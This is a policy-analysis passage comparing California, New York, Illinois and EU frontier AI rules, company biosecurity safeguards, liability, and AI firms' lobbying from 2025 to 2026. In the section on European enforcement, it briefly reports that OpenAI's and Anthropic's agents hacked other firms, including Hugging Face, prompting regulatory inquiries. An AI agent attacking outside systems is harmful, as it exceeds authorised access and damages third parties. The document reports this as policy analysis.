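A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. It has 15 days to report a serious incident, compared with 72 hours in New York.

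The incidents that California counts as serious are quite rare. Theft of a model's weights qualifies only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a nerve agent would not qualify by itself, because harm from a catastrophic risk must have occurred. The European definition also centres on harm, but the Code's rules on reporting major security breaches apply to stolen weights even if nobody is hurt.

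Neither California nor New York revived the part of Biden's order most specific to biology, the lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The biological model Evo 2 falls below the state and European thresholds, and a DNA model probably would not count as general-purpose anyway.

### Laws built on the companies' own promises

SB 53 lets each company set its own maximum level of biological risk and choose its own safeguards, but requires it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework containing those decisions. Legislators wanted to bring the less careful companies up to the standard of the others. They wrote in their findings that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough.

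State legislators had moved from liability for harm towards transparency after the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York's RAISE bill was originally more demanding. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would also have required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of disasters killing more than 100 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general could have sued a company whose safeguards fell short, regardless of what the company had promised in its framework.

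That duty does not appear in Davis Polk's account of the final act. The original version would have come much closer to requiring the safeguards themselves. New York also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois added the strongest check on whether companies do as they promise. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe its annual independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. But the audit and the duty to have a framework both begin only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own policy, but it is much less useful when the policy itself is too weak.

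Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues against this approach, saying that "mere transparency is insufficient". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, is more sympathetic. It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules might soon be wrong, so it is better to let companies design their own practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give government the power to check it. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws.

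The second view is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it implies that the law cannot yet be forcing companies to do what works, since its purpose is to find out what does. The checking was also unfinished a year after SB 53 passed, when Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies should have to write them. One of them has since joined the California office that receives the reports and another has joined Anthropic, so the group of people who understand these laws is fairly small.

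### Washington tries to stop the states

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to block them. In spring 2025 the House's budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws aimed specifically at AI. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the ban would have been an express preemption, in which Congress states outright that federal law overrides state law. The Senate removed the ban that summer. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* objected to the removal, arguing that overlapping state rules would burden experiments.

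Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which targeted the laws he considered most onerous and excessive. It directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and tied some federal broadband money to a state's willingness to accept a "minimally burdensome" national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make the law expensive to defend and make a governor hesitate to support it.

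If Trump's order was meant to deter states from regulating advanced AI, it failed in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. The final version was weaker, but she had already made her approval conditional on amendments bringing it closer to California's law, so it isn't clear how much Trump had to do with that. The following summer, Illinois passed a law with stricter checks than New York's or California's.

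Congress could still override all three laws, and the draft that senators discussed in 2026 would have done so in exchange for federal duties. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That makes Congress unlikely to override the laws without imposing federal duties, though it might still accept a trade like the one in the draft.

Anthropic has argued that Congress should not preempt state law on catastrophic risk unless it passes a law at least as strong as the strictest measures the company proposes. This position fits a company that already meets the state standards and wants its competitors to have to meet them too, better than it fits one that wants as little regulation as possible.

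In practice, the laws of a few states apply to developers nationwide, because large companies are unlikely to build one model for Illinois and another for Texas. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks they are moving American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, also describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state rules.

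### Did the rules come first?

The federal reporting duty ended on 20 January 2025 and the European duties began on 2 August. The leading American developers made both of the main decisions on biological safeguards in the six months between, when no comparable duty applied to them.

| Date | Rules | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2025 | SB 53 introduced in California | |
| 20 January 2025 | Federal reporting duty ends | |
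| March 2025 | Third draft of the European Code | |
| 22 May 2025 | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections |
| 10 July 2025 | Final version of the Code | |
| 17 July 2025 | | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High |
| 1 August 2025 | | Google reports its first CBRN alert |
| 2 August 2025 | European duties begin | |
| 20 August 2025 | | xAI publishes its finished framework |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 becomes law | |
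| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| 24 February 2026 | | Anthropic drops its promise to pause |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can impose fines | |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's and Illinois's laws take effect | |

Judging by the dates alone, neither company was obeying a rule when it acted. Anthropic acted ten weeks before any of these duties applied to it and more than fourteen months before European regulators could fine it. OpenAI acted sixteen days before the European duties began.

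But companies prepare for rules before they take effect, and Europe had given plenty of notice. The AI Act became law in 2024 with a public timetable. The European Commission published its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March, with 16 commitments for the most advanced models. According to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025), the Commission originally planned to publish the final Code on 2 May. When Anthropic was planning the launch of Claude Opus 4, it may well have expected the Code to be final by then.

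The expectation of European rules is therefore a serious alternative to conviction as an explanation for the timing. This explanation is stronger for OpenAI, which had the finished text for a week before it released ChatGPT agent and had presumably followed the drafts. The Code's safety margin also supports both companies' decision to add protections when the tests were inconclusive.

There are reasons to doubt that European rules were the main cause. Anthropic had published a biological threshold in 2023 and a description of its planned ASL-3 protections in October 2024, well before the third draft. It acted on Claude Opus 4 because of a decision it made after launching its previous model. A company concerned only with European penalties could also have waited another year, until fines were possible, and seen in the meantime what the AI Office considered adequate.

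OpenAI also monitored every conversation, not just those with European customers. This is weaker evidence against the influence of European rules than it seems, because running different safeguards in different places is inconvenient. But a company that resented the cost of monitoring might have accepted that inconvenience.

State law is a much less plausible cause in 2025. SB 53 was still a bill when both companies acted, and for part of that time Congress was considering a ban that would have made it unenforceable. A developer making plans in May 2025 could not have known whether California would be allowed to regulate AI. Sacks might reply that Anthropic was trying to encourage state laws rather than comply with them, and the dates don't rule this out.

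xAI's publication dates match the new rules more closely than other developers' do. The company published its overdue safety report on Grok 4 and its finished framework less than three weeks after the European duties began. By the end of the year it had replaced that framework with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", just before SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework".

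xAI had also promised a framework at Seoul, and critics had complained loudly about Grok 4, so the law may not deserve all the credit. Still, a company that was slow to document its safeguards voluntarily became quicker around the time the law required it to. The comparison with Anthropic suggests that regulation does most to change the companies that were doing least, which is what California's legislators were hoping for.

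Google may have acted because of the European rules or for other reasons. It reported its CBRN alert the day before the European duties began, but this was also two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and Google's own tests had given it a reason to report. Its revised framework followed on 22 September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares the companies' frameworks with the requirements of the Code.

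### Does any rule demand these protections?

The European Code comes closest to taking the place of federal pressure. Its examples of suitable safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, limiting access to vetted users and cleaning the training data. Anthropic and OpenAI use all or nearly all of these for biology. But the Code lets developers use other safeguards if they work well enough.

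Under the Code, what counts as "well enough" depends partly on what other developers do. The Code defines best practice as whatever the developers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks. State of the art goes further, and signatories recognise that they will often have to reach it. Once several leading companies run biology classifiers, a company without one has to explain why its own approach is as good.

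This turns a voluntary practice into something like a legal standard, without EU regulators having to specify how a classifier should work. The first companies to adopt a safeguard can therefore raise costs for the rest, as the regulatory-strategy explanation would predict. If all the leading developers weakened their classifiers together, the standard would weaken too, though they would still have to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

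Companies and regulators influenced each other. Anthropic said that the European safety frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, including the assessment of CBRN risks. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code acknowledged feedback from developers. Anthropic had also written in 2023 that it designed its policy in the spirit of emerging proposals in the EU and elsewhere. A close match between a company's safeguards and the Code is therefore poor evidence that either caused the other.

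In one respect the Code seems stricter than Anthropic's voluntary standard. The footnote that Anthropic rewrote in May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The Code requires a security goal that covers insider threats, which it defines to include senior managers and members of the research team, the sort of people who have access to the weights. Developers can phase in the measures as their models improve, and Anthropic did keep controls on such employees. But it would have had some trouble arguing that the footnote covered everything the Code requires.

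Anthropic went beyond what the rules required when it blocked nearly all biology questions on Claude Fable 5. The Code encourages developers to find targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing a model's value to medicine. The narrower block Anthropic adopted in August arguably fit that guidance better than the original.

American state law requires less. A framework under SB 53 must describe how the company applies "mitigations", and refusal training and account bans alone would probably satisfy that requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise practices that the company and many others already followed. The law therefore cannot explain why those companies adopted the practices.

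### Could a company now switch its classifiers off?

Suppose a developer decided in late 2026 that its biology classifiers annoyed too many customers and wanted to remove them.

In Europe, a signatory that wanted to remove its classifiers would have to reassess the model first. The Code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, and a deliberate change that undermines the developer's argument for safety requires a new assessment before the changed version goes on sale. The company would have to tell the AI Office why the risk was acceptable without the classifiers. It would probably have told the office some months earlier that the classifiers were part of the reason the risk was acceptable. It might be able to justify the change if its other safeguards had improved. If it simply wanted to save money, it would have to submit a weak written argument to the office,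 which can take the model off the market.

A company could remove its classifiers more easily under California's SB 53. If its framework promised classifiers, it would have to change the framework and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days after the change, but it would not need permission. If the framework promised only suitable mitigations, the company might not have to change it. Removing the classifiers in secret would be riskier, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

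California's fines are unlikely to determine whether developers keep their safeguards. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the state counts as large, and far less for the leading developers. For most developers, embarrassment is probably a larger part of the penalty than the fine. In Europe, the maximum fine for that smallest company would be at least €15 million, and the threat of a recall is worse than either fine.

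A developer's fear of the European penalties depends on whether it expects the AI Office to use them. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

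Those incidents involved hacking. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by October the AI Office was reportedly investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other firms. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such attacks, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices. Uuk's newsletter described the Commission as still gathering information.

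No comparable European action over biological weapons has become public. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that regulators shouldn't ignore biological risks just because there had been no visible "warning shot". Regulators may not have enough time to address these risks, because the AI Office's safety unit had 38 staff a year after the Code's chairs recommended 100 in July 2025.

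A developer that removed its biology classifiers would have to report the change. It could therefore reasonably expect the Commission to notice, but would have little idea how the Commission would respond. That uncertainty is probably a reason to keep them. The classifiers have also become much cheaper, at least at Anthropic, so even a small chance of a recall could outweigh the savings from removing them.

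### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic's response to California's SB 53 is the best evidence on whether the law keeps developers to their promises. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a new Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. Anthropic wrote that the law ensured that commitments like these "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies.

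Two months later Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. SB 53 did not prevent this, and it isn't clear that it was meant to, since it does not require companies to promise a pause and allows them to change their frameworks if they explain why. Anthropic explained the change at length, but it had published lists of changes to its policy before any law required them. The episode is consistent with the claim that companies can no longer abandon their promises quietly, but it does little to show that the law is the reason.

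Because Anthropic keeps two documents, it can make ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and withdraw them later without changing the framework that regulators enforce. The separation may be incomplete. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which fairly describes the Responsible Scaling Policy too. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages such risks, including in a voluntary policy.

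Anthropic's new voluntary policy left out radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer mentioned hacking, but its compliance framework, as the company had described it in December, covered all of these. Perhaps Anthropic had lost interest in those risks but the law required it to keep assessing them. Or perhaps it removed them from the voluntary policy because the compliance framework already covered them, in which case a legal requirement had replaced a voluntary commitment.

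Something similar happened at OpenAI. In April 2025 it stopped formally tracking persuasion, nuclear and radiological risks. Later that year it signed a European Code that requires it to assess all three, though the Code calls persuasion "harmful manipulation". OpenAI can do these assessments outside its Preparedness Framework and largely out of public view, so they may be perfunctory. But on paper, the Code restored duties that OpenAI had voluntarily given up. There were no such duties to restore for chemical and biological weapons, because neither company had stopped assessing them.

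## What else could have kept the safeguards in place?

A developer might keep its biology classifiers even if no regulator required them and nobody in the company feared a pandemic. The victims of an attack could sue it, its customers could leave, and its researchers could resign. None of these pressures ended when Trump revoked the federal reporting duty. Legal liability is probably the strongest of them, although it explains keeping a safeguard much better than adopting one.

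### The legal risk of removing a safeguard

Under American negligence law, an injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. The details vary by state, and American courts do not appear to have ruled on a weapons attack planned with a chatbot's help.

Courts often judge reasonable care by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula in which a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. A classifier only makes an attack less likely, so P here has to be the reduction in probability. Suppose a classifier cuts the yearly chance of an attack causing $100 billion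 in damage by one in 10,000. That prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, so under this formula a company that could run the classifier for less would be careless not to. Nobody knows the real numbers, but when the possible loss is that large, even a tiny reduction in risk can justify an expensive precaution.

A developer that removed its classifiers would be easier to sue than one that had never built any. It could hardly argue that the precaution was impractical after running it for a year. Its system cards would show that it knew about the danger, or at least that it could not rule the danger out. If its competitors still ran classifiers, a court could treat that as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what a reasonable developer does. If Anthropic removed its classifiers, its success in making them cheaper would also count against it, because the precaution had become less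 of a burden.

The risk of lawsuits is a good reason to leave a working safeguard in place. It explains the original decisions in May and July 2025 less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI created much of the incriminating record themselves. A company worried only about lawsuits would have had some reason to write less down. But a record of careful testing also helps a defendant, so the company's lawyers might have disagreed about how much to record.

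Victims would find causation hardest to prove. They would normally have to show that the attack would probably not have happened without the model's help, which is difficult if the attacker also used textbooks and other chatbots. Courts are sometimes reluctant to hold a company liable for a stranger's deliberate crime, though less so when the missing precaution was meant to prevent that crime. A company also can't pay more than it has. An attack that killed a few thousand people would already bankrupt a developer, which would have nothing more to lose if the attack killed a million, so liability gives too little incentive to prevent the worst attacks.

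Current lawsuits help only a little in judging this risk. In September 2026 OpenAI was facing new suits over a deadly school shooting in Canada, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Such cases may help settle when a developer is responsible for a user's violence, but they don't concern the removal of a weapons filter. In October, Law360 reported, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, which suggests the sponsor thought it was too hard.

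At least one developer took liability seriously in early 2025. In a March submission to the White House, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked for liability protections for companies that joined a voluntary testing scheme, and complained of uncertainty created by "some state-based liability regimes". He was thinking mainly of state AI bills such as SB 1047, but companies don't usually ask for protection from risks they consider trivial.

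### Insurers and investors

An insurer could make a classifier a condition of cover, as it might require a warehouse to have sprinklers. But insurers have a reason to do this only if they expect to pay when a developer is careless. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) therefore describes insurance as a complement to clear tort liability, not a replacement for it. As long as liability for an AI-assisted attack remains unclear, insurance probably adds little. No insurer is publicly known to have demanded biological safeguards from a developer.

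Obligations to investors might also have kept safeguards in place, since companies that sell shares to the American public have to disclose their material risks. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, have warned in annual reports for years that problems with AI could damage their reputations or expose them to legal claims. Warnings this general don't commit a company to any particular safeguard. A company that told investors it relied on classifiers to prevent weapons misuse would be more constrained, because quietly removing them might mislead shareholders. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both private companies in 2025, so securities law is a poor explanation for what they did that year.

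### Customers push both ways

Most business customers have no use for detailed virology. A bank that uses Claude for customer service loses nothing when Claude refuses to discuss enhancing a pathogen, and it would probably prefer not to depend on a model that had just been in the news for helping a terrorist. Developers could plausibly have kept the filters for this reason, but there is little public evidence that customers asked for them.

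The best-documented pressure from users worked against the safeguards. Researchers objected when Claude Fable 5 sent nearly all their biology questions to a weaker model, and Anthropic narrowed the restriction two months later. The company had said from the beginning that it wanted to reduce false alarms, so the complaints may only have sped up the change. Commercial pressure seems to favour filters just strict enough to prevent a scandal.

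Governments and drug companies give developers a different commercial reason to keep safeguards. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a plan to give vetted institutions, including national laboratories and defence research organisations, stronger biology models than the public can use. OpenAI had already launched an access route for government partners. Access would be monitored, limited to certain users and purposes, and revocable. OpenAI argued that the controls that reduce misuse also help responsible institutions use AI safely.

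A filter on ordinary users has some commercial value because it lets a developer block a capability for the public and sell it separately to approved customers. Without controls, the developer would have to release the capability to everybody or to nobody. Most programmes that offer this access date from 2026, however, so they help explain why developers kept and extended their safeguards, but not why they introduced them.

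The commercial explanation also has to account for the sales that developers gave up. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in drug development. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, noted that Anthropic withheld this and other research biology from general use in its most capable model. Scientists would presumably have paid for it. Anthropic may have been preserving the market for a later vetted product, but forgoing those sales in the meantime would have been expensive.

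By early 2026, Anthropic's narrow filters cost so little to run, and interrupted so few users, that a company could keep similar ones because it mildly feared lawsuits, had a nervous government customer, or simply didn't want to reopen an old decision. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that companies kept them out of conviction rather than for one of these reasons.

### Staff and reputation

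Staff at AI companies can change major decisions. In 2018, Google chose not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Neither dispute was about biological weapons. Employees also do not always push for more oversight, as OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him.

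There is no public case of staff saving a CBRN safeguard that executives wanted to remove. Staff might have had no influence over such decisions, or executives might never have tried to remove one, perhaps because they knew how staff would react. The second possibility has some support, since anyone at OpenAI who wanted to remove ChatGPT agent's protections would likely have faced opposition from Boaz Barak, who had publicly defended them.

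Staff pressure still depends on conviction. If executives keep a classifier because their researchers would otherwise resign, the safeguard survives because those researchers believe in it. It would then depend on the company continuing to hire researchers like them.

Reputational pressure has mostly affected developers' safety documentation. Google and xAI published overdue safety documents after public criticism, though both had other reasons to publish. Anthropic did not restore its promise to pause, despite criticism.

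Reputation also influenced what Anthropic asked of legislators. The company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, California's earlier safety bill, and preferred SB 53 partly because the newer bill treated small companies differently from large ones. "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition", a company representative said in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A month later, Sacks made much the same accusation.

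### What developers asked Washington for in 2025

The White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan drew more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. The leading developers replied in March 2025, after the reporting duty had ended and before the administration's views on biological weapons were known. Their replies are useful because the developers had a strong incentive to tell the new government what it wanted to hear.

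Anthropic (2025) warned that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. The company asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, write national security tests with developers and intelligence agencies, and hire people able to run them. It also wrote that developers, including Anthropic, should have to test for critical national security risks if the government gathered evidence that AI posed them.

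Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek's R1, a freely downloadable Chinese model, had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be dangerous. The example supported Anthropic's case for government testing and also made a competitor look bad. Its most detailed demands were for stricter export controls on AI chips, which would mainly have restricted chipmakers and Chinese developers.

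OpenAI wanted a federal partnership that was "purely voluntary and optional". Companies that joined would get an easier path to government contracts, protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, and classified intelligence about threats, including CBRN weapons. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and argued that such laws would help China, whose companies were harder to regulate. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had loudly called for AI legislation a year or two before, and that most leading companies had already volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden. OpenAI was therefore asking for new benefits in return for something it had largely agreed to already.

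Google also wanted Congress to replace what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI with a national framework focused on security. The developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), told the White House that it worked mainly on a few severe risks, and put chemical and biological ones first.

All these companies treated weapons as a proper subject for government, but they differed over whether the government should be able to require anything. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to the finished plan, Anthropic welcomed the emphasis on testing but still wanted transparency standards for developers, which the plan did not impose.

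### California's bill

The companies disagreed again over SB 53 that summer. In a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 11 August 2025, OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with state law (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI was joining the European Code anyway, so this arrangement would probably have added few duties.

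Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, in the last week before the legislature's deadline. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but that powerful AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one. This put it at odds with Google and OpenAI, which had asked Washington to override such rules.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 had some value, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, but the state Senate had already passed the bill by 37 votes to none (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The bill also codified voluntary commitments that developers had already made, according to a California State Senate press release.

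### The letter about synthetic DNA

On 4 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a joint letter to legislators, as did Meta's chief AI officer. Nobody from xAI or Amazon is on the published list of signatories. Quartz (2026) reported that two Washington policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, had organised the letter.

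*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, a letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation in 2026, asked Congress to make screening mandatory for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA and for makers of the machines that produce them. Sellers would also have to keep records, so that investigators could trace a weapon back to its source even if the buyer had split the order into sequences that each looked harmless.

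The letter did not ask for rules on AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, described the executives as seeking safeguards against a threat their own technology had helped create. A cynic might say they were asking another industry to pay for those safeguards.

This is a little unfair, because much of the DNA industry agreed. The chief executives of the DNA companies Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed the letter, and so did the chair of the industry's voluntary screening consortium. Their companies also had an interest in a law, because a company that already screens its orders has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and a law would remove the difference. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that uniform screening rules would work against regulatory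 capture. Several screening tools are free, so a small company could comply without spending much.

Many of the other signatories had nothing obvious to gain, including the biosecurity researchers Tom Inglesby and Kevin Esvelt, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The signatories conceded that the evidence on present danger was "genuinely mixed" and said that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. Screening is good policy, and the AI executives were right to support it. But since it would have cost them almost nothing, their signatures are weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice to prevent an attack.

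### OpenAI changes its position

Three months later, OpenAI asked for binding rules on itself. In a 9 September post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements for the few laboratories with the most capable models, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reports. At least on this occasion, OpenAI's direct lobbying matched its public statement. It emailed congressional offices the same day urging them to pass safety legislation, according to Punchbowl News, as cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

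Lehane endorsed four California bills in the same post. One, AB 1864, would require DNA companies and makers of synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. The others concerned independent assessors, AI auditors and children's use of chatbots. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. He described all four as still on their way to the governor, but The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that Newsom had signed two the day before, so OpenAI's support came too late to affect those two.

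On 15 September OpenAI backed three federal bills that it said would help stop AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses. Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) names them as the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Scale Biology Act.

The first of these, an odd choice for a biosecurity measure, would direct the energy secretary to build a single portal where researchers could find high-quality biological data. Its sponsor, Senator Todd Young, said it would "unleash researchers to focus on innovation" and protect the data from China, according to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026). Better data could help scientists develop vaccines, and the portal might make it easier to control who sees which data. But it could also help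 AI companies build better biology models, which OpenAI sells. Steph Guerra, a biosecurity researcher at RAND, told Owens that only legitimate scientists should be able to use the datasets most open to misuse. The portal would improve security much more with that restriction.

The same day, OpenAI supported a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would require the largest AI companies to have independent evaluators assess their models' safety. CBS News reported that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

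| Request | Made by | Who would have new duties |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing if evidence shows critical risk | Anthropic, March 2025 | AI developers |
| Voluntary testing, with protection from state rules | OpenAI, March 2025 | Nobody |
| National framework in place of state rules | Google, March 2025 | Possibly developers of frontier models |
| SB 53 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Large AI developers |
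| DNA and RNA screening | Heads of four AI companies or divisions, June 2026 | DNA companies and machine makers |
| AB 1864 | OpenAI, September 2026 | DNA companies and machine makers |
| Web of Biological Data Act | OpenAI, September 2026 | The Energy Department |
| Outside evaluation under the FRONTIER Act | OpenAI, September 2026 | The largest AI developers |

### Is biological risk a convenient subject?

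A cynical AI company might publicly emphasize the risk of biological weapons in the hope that politicians would regulate that and go no further. Almost none of its customers want to make such weapons, so a law on them would have little effect on its business, whereas laws on copyright, discrimination or children would affect its ordinary products. Such a company would probably support legal duties for other industries and oppose them for itself.

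OpenAI's March 2025 requests fit this description well, and Google's later position fits it partly. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggests a regulatory organisation for frontier AI. For less capable AI, the company says the federal government doesn't need new regimes that duplicate or conflict with existing law. Google would accept supervision of its most advanced models, but the rules for most of its products would change much less.

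OpenAI's requests of September 2026 fit this explanation much less well. Lehane wrote that the most urgent task was monitoring for misaligned models, which pursue an objective in ways that violate human intent. He also supported a bill on children and chatbots, which concerns the sort of everyday harm that talk of catastrophe is supposed to draw attention away from. Reuters noted that the heads of leading American laboratories, including OpenAI's, were calling for slower development of advanced AI. A company trying to confine regulation to pathogens would not ask for all this unless it thought broad regulation was coming anyway and wanted to help write it. The Senate had been discussing a fairly strict bill.

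Sincere concern about the danger does not easily explain OpenAI's conduct either. In March 2025 the company asked the government for a voluntary scheme and protection from state rules. Three months later it warned the public that its next models might help novices make biological weapons. A company can fear a danger and still think officials would handle it badly, but OpenAI evidently did not think this danger was serious enough to justify a legal duty to test for it, even one as mild as Biden's.

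Anthropic's record is more consistent with sincere concern. It suggested compulsory testing to an administration that had just abolished compulsory reporting, which seems unlikely to have won it favour. Its requests would also have suited its business, since it already ran the tests and its competitors would have had to catch up. Sacks would presumably say that this was why Anthropic made them. The requests alone can't establish its motive, because a sincere company that was ahead on safety would have made the same ones.

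None of this lobbying required anyone to keep a classifier running, and an executive could have signed the June letter while planning to remove one. But signing would have been risky, because the letter warned of "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that keep bad actors from biological weapons. If a signatory's company later removed its safeguards and someone used its model in an attack, the victims' lawyers could cite the letter as evidence that the company had known about the danger.

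## What does the persistence of the safeguards show about motives?

Keeping the biological and chemical safeguards is evidence of a company's conviction only to the extent that a company without conviction would have dropped them. Such a company might also have kept them out of caution or habit, so any conclusion about motives depends mostly on a guess about what it would have done in the same position.

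### What each explanation predicts

| Behaviour | Conviction predicts | Regulatory strategy predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping old safeguards | Yes, while the danger remains | Yes, while some regulator might act or the cost is low | Developers kept them |
| Adding costly new ones | Yes, as models become more dangerous | Only what a regulator would notice or soon require | Several developers added them, some before any rule applied |
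| Keeping promises about the future | Yes, unless keeping them alone would do more harm than good | Only while someone is pressing and the bill is far off | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |

Adding a safeguard that immediately hurts the business is better evidence of a company's motives than keeping an old one, because a company would usually keep an old one under either explanation. Anthropic's decision in June 2026 to block nearly all biology questions on Claude Fable 5 is probably the best example. No rule required it, and it annoyed customers. The block did let Anthropic launch without waiting for better classifiers, but a company that cared only about sales could have launched with the narrow classifiers it already had.

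Promises are harder to interpret because they are so easy to make that making one is poor evidence of a company's motives. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause thirteen months after Trump revoked Biden's order, which roughly fits the regulatory-strategy explanation, though a sincere company might have done the same. The withdrawal is some evidence that Anthropic didn't act from conviction, and it would be stronger evidence if a particular model had just met the conditions for a pause.

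"Regulatory strategy" could refer to several strategies, which predict different behavior. A company trying to avoid federal rules would have relaxed its safeguards in January 2025, while one preparing for the European Code would have been building them. A company seeking state laws that burden its competitors, as Sacks alleged, would have advertised its safeguards as widely as possible. If the explanation can mean any of these, almost nothing developers did could count against it.

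### What economists know about voluntary restraint

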